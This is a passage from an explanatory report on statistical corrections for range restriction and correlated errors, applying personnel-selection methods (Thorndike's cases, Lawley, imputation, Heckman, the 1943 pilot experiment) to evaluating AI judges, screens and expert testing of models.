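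Filtering would have hidden much of this overlap, because the shared errors were most common where Jev was most confident, and those cases never reach the second judge. A developer that compared the two judges only on the cases Jev passed to the second judge would underestimate how many mistakes they share.

### How much does a unanimous panel prove?

Some developers use a panel of AI judges and treat agreement as evidence that a verdict is right. That works well if the judges make mistakes independently. If they share mistakes, the panel is worth fewer judges than it contains. A standard estimate of its effective size is

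number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation of their errors)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this to nine models from seven families. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of three datasets about how short statements relate to each other, and Kohli took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. On the main dataset, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On the other two datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. The comparison slightly favors the best member because Kohli chose it using its results on the same questions.

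All nine judges agreed on 319 questions in the main dataset and were right on 90.9% of them. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. If a developer sent only disputed cases to human experts, the experts would never see the 29 or so questions that the whole panel got wrong.

Better judges can share even more of their mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested AI judges on which of two chatbot responses was better. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, were right far more often, 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark. But their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

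Hossain and colleagues also show how this can mislead someone comparing two AI systems. They repeatedly drew 100 examples and tested whether one system was significantly better than the other. For one category of questions, 79% of the tests found a significant difference when they counted each of the ten judges' votes as separate evidence, but only 52% did when they counted each example once. Only the first method found a significant difference in 28% of the draws, compared with 22% for questions of factual accuracy and at most 2% for mathematics and precise instruction-following.

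Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models made its evidence more independent, doubling the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models from different companies. A weak judge's mistakes may be independent simply because it makes many that stronger judges don't. A developer should therefore choose a second judge by how many of the first judge's errors it corrects, minus the new errors it introduces, rather than by its independence alone.

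### From agreement to a decision

A high correlation with the criterion also doesn't show that an evaluation is good enough to act on. In *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, Viola (2026) calculated how much a decision-maker could lose by trusting an evaluator with a given correlation. Most of the examples come from robotics, where researchers use a simulator to choose among several control programs for each task. The loss is the difference in real success rate between the chosen program and the best one.

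Viola proves that a correlation *r* can rule out the largest possible loss only if 1 − *r*² is less than 2.92 divided by the number of candidates. A correlation of 0.9 can do so for at most fourteen candidates. In four large collections of data, 766 of 798 correlations were too low to rule out any loss. Eleven robotics papers reported 51 correlations, none of which guaranteed a choice within five percentage points of the best. Even the highest, 0.995, allowed a loss of 14.4 points.

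These are worst cases, and real evaluators usually do better. One with a correlation of 0.992 lost nothing. But a simulator with a correlation of 0.83 lost 19.7 points, about twice what the researchers would have lost by ignoring it and using the best all-round program for every task. A correlation can be high just because the evaluator identifies which tasks are easy, which doesn't help choose between programs.

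To decide whether a later evaluation is worth having, a developer needs to count its consequences:

net value = (extra harmful cases caught × harm avoided per case) − (extra false alarms × cost of each) − cost of testing

"Extra" means in addition to what the screen does alone. Suppose the reviewers who made 30 extra catches at a cost of $30,000 also blocked 500 harmless outputs, and each of those mistakes cost $10. The total cost would be $35,000, so the reviewers would be worth keeping if each harmful output would have done more than about $1,170 of damage.

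False alarms can be the biggest drawback of a later evaluation. In Song's experiment, only about 28% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, so its 64 correct findings would have come with roughly 170 that didn't match. If an engineer needed ten minutes to dismiss each of those, the total would be 28 hours, or almost an hour for each of the 29 errors that the first reviewer had missed. The true figure is probably lower, since some of the unmatched findings may have been real errors that nobody planted.

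When the cases are models, a later evaluation usually has only a small probability of making an extra catch. Suppose expert testing costs $500,000 a year and has a one-in-fifty chance of stopping a dangerous model that the developer would otherwise have released. The testing pays for itself if that release would do more than $25 million of harm.

When a later evaluation only checks the screen's alarms, as in much dangerous-capability testing, it catches nothing the screen missed. It helps by removing false alarms, but it can also clear harmful cases by mistake. Suppose a screen flags 170 outputs, of which 80 are harmful. Experts clear 80 of the 90 harmless outputs, but also 4 of the harmful ones. If each false alarm costs $100 and the experts cost $2,000, the developer gains $6,000 before counting the 4 mistakes. The experts are worth hiring only if those 4 outputs do less than $1,500 of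 harm each, on average.

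## How do the corrections from personnel selection work?

Every correction relies on something that filtering leaves unchanged. For example, when the screen's score alone decides admission, filtering changes the correlation between the screen and a later evaluation, but not the slope of the line that predicts the later score from the screen's score. A researcher can measure that slope among the admitted cases, combine it with the spread of screen scores among all cases, and calculate what the correlation would have been without the filter. The methods differ mainly in how much the researcher has to know about the reasons for admission.

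### When the screen's score decides admission

Let X be the screen's score, Y the later evaluation's score, and r their correlation among the admitted cases. Let K be the standard deviation of X among all cases divided by its standard deviation among the admitted cases. (K is 1/u in the notation used earlier.)

If Y has a variance of s² among the admitted cases, the part of it that X predicts is r²s², and the scatter around the line is (1 − r²)s². Going back to the unfiltered population multiplies the predicted part by K² and leaves the scatter as it was. The correlation there is therefore

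R = rK / √(1 − r² + r²K²)

Suppose a screen admits half the models, and its scores have a standard deviation of 15 points among all models and 9 among those admitted. If the screen and the later evaluation correlate at 0.51 among the admitted models, K is 15/9, or 1.67, and R is 0.70.

Psychologists usually call this formula Thorndike's Case II, after Robert Thorndike's 1949 textbook on personnel selection, though Zimmermann and colleagues call it Case A. The formula requires the standard deviation of the screen's scores among all cases, but no later results for the rejected ones. In *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, Gross and Fleischman give two conditions for using it. The relationship between X and Y must be linear, with equal scatter at every value of X, and admission must depend on X alone.

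Dunbar and Linn applied the formula to their simulated selection test. The test's correlation with job performance was 0.60 before filtering and 0.398 among the upper half. The formula corrected the 0.398 to 0.577.

The same formula lowers the correlation when the sample is more varied than the population. In the earlier example of a researcher who tested only the most and least capable tenths of models, K is 0.55, and the formula brings the inflated correlation of 0.87 back to 0.70.

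Correction magnifies chance errors too. Dunbar and Linn consider 100 admitted cases with K = 2, roughly the value when a screen admits the top 27%. Correction raises a correlation of 0.277 to 0.50, and raises its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) from 0.092 to 0.135. The 95% confidence interval widens from 0.09–0.45 to 0.17–0.71. Reducing the standard error to 0.092 again would take about 117 more admitted cases, or 328 more if K were 3. Few developers have that many models to test. Pfaffel and Spiel (2016), in *Accuracy of Range Restriction Correction with Multiple Imputation*, also note that the theory behind these corrections assumes large samples.

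### When another recorded score decides admission

Suppose a developer wants to know how well its experts' ratings (X) predict harm in real use (Y), but an automated test (Z) decided which models the experts saw. K must now be calculated from the scores on Z. Filtering on Z leaves three things unchanged: the slope of X on Z, the slope of Y on Z, and the covariance between the parts of X and Y that Z doesn't predict. The covariance of X and Y in the unfiltered population is therefore their covariance among the admitted cases plus

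slope of X on Z × slope of Y on Z × (variance of Z among all cases − variance of Z among admitted cases)

The variances of X and Y grow back in the same way. Dividing the restored covariance by the restored standard deviations gives Thorndike's Case III, the three-variable formula:

R_xy = (r_xy + r_xz r_yz (K² − 1)) / √((1 + r_xz² (K² − 1)) (1 + r_yz² (K² − 1)))

Dunbar and Linn compare this correction to a partial correlation run in reverse, because it restores the part of the relationship between X and Y that filtering on Z removed.

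In Dunbar and Linn's example of incidental selection, filtering on a third variable lowered the correlation between test and performance from 0.60 to 0.414. In theory, the third variable's correlations among the people kept are about 0.78 with the test and 0.41 with performance, and K² − 1 is 1.75. The numerator of the correction is then 0.414 + 0.78 × 0.41 × 1.75 = 0.97 and the denominator is 1.63, so the corrected correlation is about 0.60. Dunbar and Linn got 0.590 from their simulated sample.

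They also applied the Case II formula to the same sample, as if the test had decided admission, and got only 0.540. Case II would have been right if the third variable had added nothing to the test score as a predictor of performance, because the filtering would then have left the line predicting performance from the test unchanged. In this sample, the third variable added a little. Researchers often use Case II in this situation because they have the test scores but no record of what decided admission, and Dunbar and Linn expect the result to be too low in most such studies.

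Another mistake, using the correlation of X and Z among all cases, makes the result too high. All three correlations in the formula have to come from the admitted cases. Brown, Oswald and Converse (2017), in *Estimating Operational Validity Under Incidental Range Restriction*, give an example in which r_xy and r_yz are 0.30, r_xz is 0.50 and K is 2, which gives a corrected correlation of 0.50. The correlation of X and Z among all cases would be 0.76, and using it in the formula would give 0.53.

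### When there are several screens

In 1943 the statistician D. N. Lawley extended the calculation to any number of screens. Instead of single variances, his version uses matrices, which are tables of variances and covariances:

C = c + B′(S − s)B

S is the matrix for the screens' scores among all cases, and s is the matrix for their scores among the admitted cases. C and c are the corresponding matrices for the other variables. B holds the weights that best predict the other variables from the screens, and B′ is B with its rows and columns swapped. With one screen, the calculation is the same as in Case III.

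Dunbar and Linn used Lawley's version of the correction for the Marine Corps courses discussed earlier and treated the ten subtests of the armed forces' aptitude battery as ten screens. On the vocabulary subtest, the finance trainees' scores had a standard deviation of 3.94, compared with 10.05 among young people nationally. Differences in spread this large explain how the correction could raise a correlation from 0.20 to 0.65.

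With successive hurdles, the correction has to be calculated in steps, because each stage has fewer cases than the one before. Mendoza and colleagues work from the first hurdle to the last. With two hurdles, they combine estimates from two groups, as in the earlier correction of added value. They estimate the line predicting the second test from the first using everyone who passed the first hurdle, and the equation predicting the criterion from both tests using those who passed both hurdles. An equation predicting the criterion from either test alone would be biased. Each added hurdle requires a new set of equations, which is one reason they prefer a more general method.

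### Filling in the missing results

Researchers can also treat range restriction as a missing-data problem. They have screen scores for all cases but later results for only some, and they use the relationship among the complete cases to estimate what results the others would have had.

This works when the missing results are "missing at random", meaning that whether a result is missing depends only on scores the researcher has. Even a screen that rejects every low scorer can meet this condition. Among models with the same recorded scores, those the experts never tested must be no more dangerous, on average, than those they did. As with verification bias, researchers can't tell from the data whether this holds, so they need outside evidence, such as knowing that the developer followed a written admission rule.

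In *maximum likelihood*, one of two standard techniques, the researcher looks for the averages, variances and correlations that would make all the recorded scores most probable, including those of rejected cases. A common algorithm uses the current estimates of these values to fill in the missing results, recalculates the values, and repeats until they stop changing. In simple designs, the Case II and Case III formulas give maximum likelihood estimates.

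With *multiple imputation*, a program predicts each missing result from the recorded scores, then adds random scatter like that among the complete cases. Without the scatter, every filled-in case would sit exactly on the prediction line, and the correlation would be too high. The program repeats this many times, varying the line within its margin of error. The researcher analyses each completed data set as usual and averages the answers. The standard error is calculated partly from how much the answers differ between data sets, so the researcher can get one even for designs with several hurdles.

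To estimate added value with either technique, the researcher calculates R² in the restored data for the screen alone and for both scores together, then subtracts the first from the second. Mendoza and colleagues simulated 300 applicants with scores on two tests and a criterion, all correlated at 0.50 in the population. Of these applicants, 200 passed the first test, and 100 of those passed the second. The last column below comes from subtracting their figures.

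| Method | R² of the first test | R² of both tests | Added by the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the population | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| The 100 admitted applicants, uncorrected | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Stepwise formulas | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Multiple imputation, 10 data sets | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Multiple imputation, 20 data sets | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

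The uncorrected gain is too small partly because the second test had also decided who went on. This is a single simulated sample, so the ranking of the methods could easily be due to chance. But the difference between the results with 10 and 20 imputed data sets comes entirely from the random numbers used in the imputation, and it is large enough to change a decision. Adding data sets takes little computing time, so a developer should use many more than 20 and check that the estimate stops changing.

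*Estimating Incremental Validity Under Missing Data* found that maximum likelihood usually does better than dropping the incomplete cases. The exception is the partial correlation described earlier, which needs no correction.

These corrections require the rejected cases' screen scores. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, complain that organisations sometimes discard these scores, and recommend keeping them in anonymised form. Mendoza and colleagues also recommend recording anything else that might have influenced admission, because the extra variables make the estimates less sensitive to violations of the assumption.

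### Pass-or-fail outcomes

When the outcome is a verdict of harmful or harmless instead of a score, its correlation with the screen's risk score depends on the prevalence of harmful outputs. Suppose harmful outputs average 1.5 points higher than harmless ones on the risk score, and each group has a standard deviation of 1 point. The correlation is 0.60 if half of all outputs are harmful, but 0.41 if a tenth are. A correction therefore requires the prevalence among all outputs, but reviewers see only the prevalence among those the screen sent on. Older corrections for verdicts required the researcher to know or assume the overall prevalence.

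Pfaffel and colleagues estimate the prevalence and correlation with multiple imputation. They first fit a logistic regression to the admitted cases to estimate the probability of each verdict at each screen score. They then extend the curve to the rejected cases and randomly draw a verdict for each from its estimated probability, repeating the draws to create multiple completed data sets. An unreviewed output with an estimated 20% chance of being harmful would count as harmful in about 4 of 20 data sets. They calculate the prevalence and correlation in each data set and average the results to get the corrected figures.

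The Begg–Greenes correction follows the same logic for a screen that gives only two results. There is no curve to extend, so reviewers have to read some outputs of each kind. Pfaffel and colleagues' method doesn't need reviews of rejected outputs, but it assumes the curve holds in a region where it has no data. They urge caution when more than 70% of results are missing, and a screen that sends one message in a hundred to reviewers leaves 99% missing. The method also fails if the reviewers reach the same verdict on every output they see, and their simulations excluded any sample with fewer than five cases of either outcome.

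### Measurement error

Random error in an evaluation also weakens correlations. If two teams of experts would score the same model differently, neither team's scores can correlate perfectly with anything. The *reliability* of a score is the correlation between two independent measurements of the same cases. Charles Spearman's correction from 1904 divides the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability:

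R = r / √(reliability of Y)

To correct for error in both X and Y, the researcher divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Personnel psychologists usually correct only for error in the criterion, because an employer has to use the test with whatever error it has. A developer is in the same position with its evaluations. If experts' ratings of harm serve as the criterion, it makes sense to correct for the experts' inconsistency, but correcting for noise in the evaluation being judged would make it look more precise than it is in use.

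Filtering lowers reliability as well as correlation, because it reduces the real differences between cases but leaves the measurement error the same size. The order of the two corrections therefore determines which reliability the researcher should use. In an example from Brown and colleagues, r is 0.30, K is 2, and the criterion's reliability is 0.60 among the admitted cases.

If the researcher corrects for measurement error first, they should use the reliability from the admitted cases. Dividing 0.30 by √0.60 gives 0.39, and the Case II formula raises this to 0.64.

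If the researcher corrects for range restriction first, 0.30 becomes 0.53. The next step needs the reliability in the unfiltered population, which is

1 − (1 − 0.60) / (1 − r² + r²K²) = 0.69

Dividing 0.53 by √0.69 gives 0.64 again. Mixing up the two reliabilities gives 0.69 in this order, which is too high, and 0.61 in the first order, which is too low.

With the three-variable formula, the researcher has to divide every correlation involving the criterion, including its correlation with the variable that decided admission. In Brown and colleagues' example of incidental selection, the correlation then rises from 0.30 to 0.61 instead of 0.50.

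The correction becomes unstable when reliability is low. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how closely an information-based measure of a task tracks an AI judge's accuracy. For peer-review data, where reliability was low, one version of the calculation gave a correlation above 1, which is impossible, in 42% of resamples.

### When nobody recorded the deciding variable

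Case III requires scores on the variable that decided admission, and these often don't exist. Le and Schmidt's *Correcting for Indirect Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2006) mentions recommendation letters and people's own decisions about whether to apply. For AI models, the equivalent might be a release meeting where people weighed many results but never recorded a total.

Hunter, Schmidt and Le proposed a correction for this situation, known as Case IV, which Le and Schmidt describe and test. Hunter, Schmidt and Le assume that whatever decided admission is related to the criterion only through the *true score* on X, the score X would give without measurement error. If so, the researcher can infer how much admission narrowed the range of true scores and apply the Case II formula to them.

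Suppose a university group's honesty test has a reliability of 0.80 across all models. Among released models, the standard deviation of its scores is 0.80 times what it is across all models, and the scores correlate at 0.30 with a measure of misbehaviour in use. That measure has a reliability of 0.60 among released models.

1. Set the test's variance across all models at 1. True differences account for 0.80 of it and error for 0.20. Among the released models, the total is 0.80² = 0.64. The error is still 0.20, so true differences account for 0.44. Their standard deviation has shrunk by a factor of √(0.44 / 0.80) = 0.74, more than the test's scores suggest.
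2. The test's reliability among the released models is 0.44 / 0.64 = 0.69. Correcting for error in both measures gives 0.30 / √(0.69 × 0.60) = 0.47.
3. The Case II formula, with K = 1 / 0.74 = 1.35, gives 0.58.

If the group had wrongly assumed that its own test decided the releases, it would have calculated 0.52. Both figures describe the relationship between error-free measures, so the test as actually used would predict less well.

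*Revisiting Case IV* objects that the assumption is untestable and may be hard to meet. If a company shelved models because of behaviour that the university's test doesn't measure, and that behaviour also predicts harm, then the decision is related to the criterion through that behaviour, not only through what the test measures.

A different correction allows for such a route but requires the spread of both variables in the unfiltered population. If one unrecorded variable decided admission and is related to X and Y in the same direction, then

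R_xy = r_xy u_x u_y + √((1 − u_x²)(1 − u_y²))

Each u is the standard deviation among the admitted cases divided by the standard deviation among all cases. The square root equals the amount that filtering subtracted, so the researcher doesn't need to observe the variable that decided admission. *Correction for Range Restriction in Meta‐Analysis Revisited* develops a method of this kind, called Case V. The method requires standard deviations among all cases, which rules it out for most criteria, since harm in use is unknown for models that were never released. Two evaluations that both ran on every model could meet this requirement.

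The choice between these assumptions can change the correlation more than the filtering did. *Indirect Selection*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the scores of people who took both the SAT and the ACT, two American college admission tests. Among all of them, scores on the mathematics part of the SAT correlated with ACT scores at 0.608. Among those with more than 600 points on the verbal part of the SAT, the correlation was 0.493. Assuming that the verbal cut-off affected ACT scores only through mathematics scores gives a corrected correlation of 0.570. The formula with both spreads gives 0.690. Both are closer to 0.608 than the uncorrected 0.493 is, but they differ by 0.120, slightly more than the 0.115 by which filtering had lowered the correlation.

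### Heckman's two-step model

In economics, Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* takes a different approach to selection for unrecorded reasons. It treats the resulting bias as the effect of leaving a variable out of a regression, and shows how to estimate that variable and add it to the regression.

Suppose a developer's staff decide which models to send to experts partly from recorded test scores and partly from hunches. If they send a model whose scores gave it only a 10% chance of being sent, they probably had a strong hunch about it. If its scores gave it a 90% chance, we can infer little about their hunches. When the hunches have some merit, experts will tend to rate the model with the 10% chance worse than its test scores predict.

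The first step uses all models, admitted or not, to estimate each one's probability of admission from the recorded information. A formula based on the bell curve converts this probability into the average strength of the unrecorded reasons among models admitted with that probability:

λ = height of the bell curve at the cut-off / probability of admission

λ is 0.20 for a model with a 90% chance of admission, 0.80 for one with a 50% chance and 1.75 for one with a 10% chance. In the second step, the researcher uses the admitted models to predict the experts' rating from the test scores and λ together. The weight on λ absorbs the effect of the hunches, and the slope on the test scores is then free of selection bias if the model's assumptions hold.

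λ is hard to separate from the other predictors because it is calculated from the same records. If test scores alone predict admission, λ is a slightly curved function of those scores. Only the curve distinguishes its effect from theirs, and the curve's shape comes from assuming a normal distribution. The researcher therefore needs a variable that affects admission but has no effect of its own on the outcome. The number of expert testers available that week might work, since models that arrive in a busy week are less likely to be tested, but there is no reason for them to be more dangerous.

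In Dunbar and Linn's simulation, the correction was imprecise because the variable that decided admission overlapped too much with the test, correlating with it at 0.90. The true slope of performance on the test was 0.60. Among the upper half, the correction raised the estimated slope from 0.529 to 0.597 but more than doubled the standard error, from 0.023 to 0.053. Among the top tenth, it raised the estimate from 0.407 to 0.720, with a standard error of 0.239. The weight on λ was also too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so a researcher could have concluded that there was no selection bias to correct.

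Without a suitable extra variable, a researcher can still gauge how large the bias might be. *On identification and estimation of Heckman models* (Cook, Lee and Newberger, 2021) provides software that lets the researcher set the correlation between the unrecorded reasons for admission and the unexplained part of the outcome. The developer could try values such as 0, 0.3 and 0.6 and check whether its conclusion holds for each.

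### What each method requires

| Method | Data needed | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case II | Correlation among admitted cases; spread of the screen's scores among all cases | Screen's score alone decides admission; straight line, equal scatter | Correlation between screen and later evaluation |
| Case III | Three correlations among admitted cases; spread of the deciding variable among all cases | One recorded variable decides admission; straight lines, equal scatter | Correlation between two other variables |
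| Lawley's matrices | Covariances among admitted cases; covariances of all screens among all cases | Recorded screens decide admission; straight lines, equal scatter | All correlations, and added value |
| Maximum likelihood or multiple imputation | Individual records, including rejected cases' screen scores | Admission depends only on recorded scores; a correct model of the scores | All correlations, and added value; imputation also gives standard errors |
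| Imputation with logistic regression | The same, with verdicts of both kinds among admitted cases | The same, and the curve continues among rejected cases | Prevalence, and correlation with the verdict |
| Spearman's correction | Reliability from the group that matches the order of correction | Random, independent errors | Correlation without measurement error |
| Case IV | Correlation among admitted cases; spread of X among all cases; reliabilities | Deciding variable is related to the criterion only through the true score on X | Correlation between true scores |
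| Case V type | Correlation among admitted cases; spread of both variables among all cases | One deciding variable, with known directions of its relationships | Correlation between the two variables |
| Heckman's two steps | Records of all cases; a variable that affects admission but not the outcome | Normally distributed unrecorded influences; a correct admission model | Slopes and intercept for predicting the outcome |

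## How accurate were the corrections where they could be checked?

The surest way to check a correction is to admit cases that the screen would normally reject. The US Army Air Forces did this in 1943, when they sent more than a thousand men into pilot training regardless of their test scores.

### The pilot experiment

Applicants normally had to pass two screens. The first was a written qualifying exam, which between a quarter and a half of them failed. Those who passed took about twenty more tests, some on paper and some on machines that measured coordination and reaction time. Psychologists combined the results into a pilot score from 1 to 9. By the end of 1944, the minimum scores for aircrew training were high enough to disqualify about 70% of the men who took this second set of tests.

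*The Aviation Psychology Program in the Army Air Forces* (Flanagan, 1948) reports that some officers opposed the experiment because the tests seemed to be working and a study might reveal serious defects. The experiment went ahead, and about 40 examining boards recruited men who wanted to be pilots, waiving the score requirements but not the physical examination. Of these men, 1,143 began the course, training alongside ordinary cadets. Their service records omitted their pilot scores, so the schools didn't know which of them the tests would have rejected.

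Only 265 graduated.

| Pilot score | Men who started | Graduated | Graduation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 199 | 113 | 57% |
| 4–6 | 502 | 136 | 27% |
| 1–3 | 442 | 16 | 4% |

Corrections assume that the trend among admitted cases continues among rejected ones. Here, the graduation rate did keep falling at scores well below the usual cut-off, and none of the roughly 150 men with a score of 1 graduated.

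The qualifying exam also predicted success. Of the 598 men who had passed it, 35% graduated, compared with 11% of the 405 who had failed. The counts in *The Classification Program* (DuBois, 1947) give rates of 28% and 9% because they include recruits who never started pilot training. The exam's correlation with graduation was 0.50. (A digitised copy of Flanagan's book has 0.40, probably a scanning error, since the graduation rates imply about 0.47.) Among 1,650 trainees who had passed both screens in the usual way, the correlation was only 0.26.

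More than three-quarters of the men in the experiment failed to finish, and four died in flying accidents. All four had pilot scores below 7, but three were breaking flying regulations at the time.

### What the two screens concealed

In *Problems and Techniques*, Thorndike (1947) used the experiment to show how much the screens weakened the tests' correlations with graduation. He compared 1,036 of the men with the 136 among them who would have met the end-of-war requirements of a pass in the exam and a pilot score of at least 7.

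| Test | All 1,036 men | The 136 who would have qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot score | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| General information | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| Instrument comprehension | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Mechanical principles | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Complex coordination | 0.40 | −0.03 |
| Arithmetic reasoning | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Finger dexterity | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Someone with results for only the 136 men might have dropped the tests of mechanical principles and coordination as useless. Both tests counted towards the pilot score, so a man who did badly on one could qualify only by doing well on others.

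The Case II formula would have raised the 0.18 to only 0.39, short of the true 0.64, if the pilot score had been normally distributed and had alone decided who qualified. The 136 men were 13% of the group, so under those assumptions K (the spread of scores among all cases divided by the spread among admitted cases) would be about 2.3. However, with so few men, the 95% confidence interval around 0.18 runs from about −0.03 to 0.39, and after correction it runs from about −0.07 to 0.70. The corrected interval includes both the true value and zero.

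The correction would have been much more accurate if only the first screen, the qualifying exam, had been applied. Among the men who passed that exam, the pilot score's correlation with graduation was 0.59, a drop of only 0.05 from the whole group's 0.64. Flanagan reports a similar average drop for the individual tests. Correcting the 0.59 with the three-variable formula, Case III, gives about 0.66, close to the true value of 0.64.

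### Corrections in ordinary training classes

Thorndike also describes a check on artificial data, which was needed because the formulas were designed for scores and graduation is a yes-or-no outcome. The analysts constructed data in which the pilot score's true correlation with success was 0.50, removed the lowest scorers and applied the Case II formula. The corrected correlation was always too low. The error was largest, at 20%, when the screen rejected 60% of candidates and 90% of the unfiltered population would have graduated.

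They then compared the formula with another method on real training records. The second method estimates the correlation from how quickly the graduation rate rises with pilot score. It also assumes that scores are normally distributed in the unfiltered population, but it doesn't require first calculating a correlation in the filtered group.

| Training | Men | Uncorrected | Case II formula | Second method |
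|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots, 20 classes | 137,000 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Navigators, 15 classes | 10,000 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Bombardiers, 9 classes | 7,000 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

These are medians across classes. The methods agree closely for pilots and navigators, although they differed by up to 0.07 in individual pilot classes. The formula gave slightly higher results than the second method, the opposite of what the artificial data had suggested. Thorndike offers two explanations. First, extra credit for flying experience gave many men the maximum score of 9, so the scores were far from normally distributed. Second, the analysts assumed a standard deviation of 2.10 for all the men tested. This was often higher than the real one, and overestimating the standard deviation makes the correction too large.

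Agreement between two methods doesn't show that either is right. The best available benchmark is the 0.59 from the experiment, because the men in ordinary classes had also passed the qualifying exam. The corrected 0.52 falls short of that, although the two figures aren't fully comparable because the 0.59 also counts men who failed the ground course before flying began. Thorndike also suspected that graduation had come to measure something slightly different in the filtered group, which no formula would fix. As the screens became stricter, the schools were still under pressure to fail a set proportion of trainees. With fewer weak trainees to remove, they increasingly failed men for reasons other than poor flying. Expert testers' grades could change meaning in the same way if the testers see only the most capable models and start grading them against one another.

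### When the correction uses the wrong variable

Simulations can test a correction more thoroughly, because the researcher knows the true correlation and can violate one assumption at a time. Dunbar and Linn report a 1982 simulation by Dunbar in which a third variable always decided admission. Dunbar corrected each sample with Case III, which uses that variable, and with Case II, which wrongly treats the test itself as the screen. The table shows the average error on a transformed scale, where 0.10 equals a difference of about 0.08 between correlations near 0.50.

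| Relationship between test and criterion | Case II, half admitted | Case II, a tenth admitted | Case III, half admitted | Case III, a tenth admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, even scatter | −0.12 | −0.15 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Line flattens at the extremes | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| Scatter narrows at the extremes | −0.12 | −0.11 | 0.00 | +0.04 |
| Both | −0.13 | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.09 |

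When half the cases were admitted, accuracy depended far more on which variable the correction used than on the shape of the relationship. Case II estimates were too low by about the same amount in every row, while Case III estimates were almost exactly right even when the method's assumptions failed. When only a tenth of the cases were admitted, the shape of the relationship also affected accuracy.

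A line that flattens at the top makes the correction too small, because the formula extends the shallow slope among the best scorers to everyone else. Narrower scatter at the top makes the correction too large, because the formula applies the best scorers' small scatter to everyone else. Psychometricians had worried about this second problem since the 1960s, when Novick and Thayer removed low scorers from real data sets and found that corrections were mostly too high where the scatter was uneven. Greener and Osburn later found the same in simulations that admitted fewer than half the cases.

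The simulation supports Dunbar and Linn's expectation that most corrections in practice will be too small, though they don't rule out corrections that are too large. Gross and Fleischman found large overcorrections when the line became steeper and the scatter narrower as scores rose. Dunbar and Linn therefore recommend plotting the data to look for curves and uneven scatter before correcting. This helps only within the range of the admitted cases, because a plot can't show the line's shape among the rejected ones.

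A 1985 study by Booth-Kewley, which Dunbar and Linn also review, used real results from seven Navy technical schools. It treated all the students who completed each course as the unfiltered population, so the true correlation was known. It then kept only the top 90% on the school's selection score, the top 80%, and so on down to the top 10%. Corrections based on several aptitude tests at once were generally closer to the true correlation than corrections based on one, and both were generally closer than the uncorrected figure.

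However, both kinds of correction were often too high. Dunbar and Linn suggest that the distribution of the criterion, the number of days a student took to finish the course, may have been responsible. A developer that uses time or cost as its criterion, such as the hours an expert needs to break a model's safeguards, could have the same problem.

### How many cases does a correction need?

An unbiased correction can still be far off in a single sample, as the earlier example with K = 2 showed. Dunbar and Linn also give standard errors for other values of K, again for 100 admitted cases and a corrected correlation of 0.50. The admitted shares in the table assume normally distributed scores.

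| K | Admitted share | Correlation before correction | Standard error before | Standard error after | Extra cases needed to offset the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 90% | 0.43 | 0.081 | 0.086 | 14 |
| 1.6 | 55% | 0.34 | 0.088 | 0.110 | 58 |
| 2.0 | 27% | 0.28 | 0.092 | 0.135 | 117 |
| 2.4 | 11% | 0.23 | 0.095 | 0.160 | 185 |
| 3.0 | 2% | 0.19 | 0.096 | 0.198 | 328 |

A lenient screen barely reduces precision. A screen that admits 2% doubles the standard error, and the 95% confidence interval around the corrected value of 0.50 runs from about 0.11 to 0.89.

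The correction is worth making only when the sample is large enough. With 100 cases and K = 2, the uncorrected correlation is too low by 0.22, much more than the corrected one's standard error of 0.135, so the corrected figure will usually be closer to the truth. Chance errors grow as the sample shrinks, but the bias stays the same size. The two figures become about equally accurate, on average, at 20 cases for K = 2 and about 30 for K = 3. Most developers' samples of models are smaller than that, and at those sizes the uncorrected figure tends to be closer despite its bias. This calculation is rough because the standard error formulas are unreliable in such small samples, and it assumes that the correction's other conditions hold.

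### One correction factor for many studies

All these checks used a known or estimated spread of scores for the group in question, which personnel psychologists often lack. The best-known figures for how well hiring methods work come from meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies, but few of those studies report how widely applicants' scores varied. Meta-analysts often calculated an average K from the studies that did report this and applied that average to the rest.

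In 2022, Sackett and colleagues argued that this practice had inflated the results. The average K came largely from predictive studies, in which an employer tests applicants, uses the scores to hire, and later measures performance. But many of the other studies were concurrent, in which researchers tested people who already had the job. The employer had hired them in some other way, so their test scores had probably lost much less of their spread.

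The size of the error depends on how closely the test resembles the hiring method the employer actually used. Suppose the test and that method each correlate at 0.40 with performance among all applicants, and the employer hires half of them. The last column shows what a meta-analyst would get by correcting the result as though the test had decided who was hired.

| Correlation between the test and the actual hiring method | Test's correlation with performance among people hired | After correction |
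|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 1 (the test decided) | 0.25 | 0.40 |

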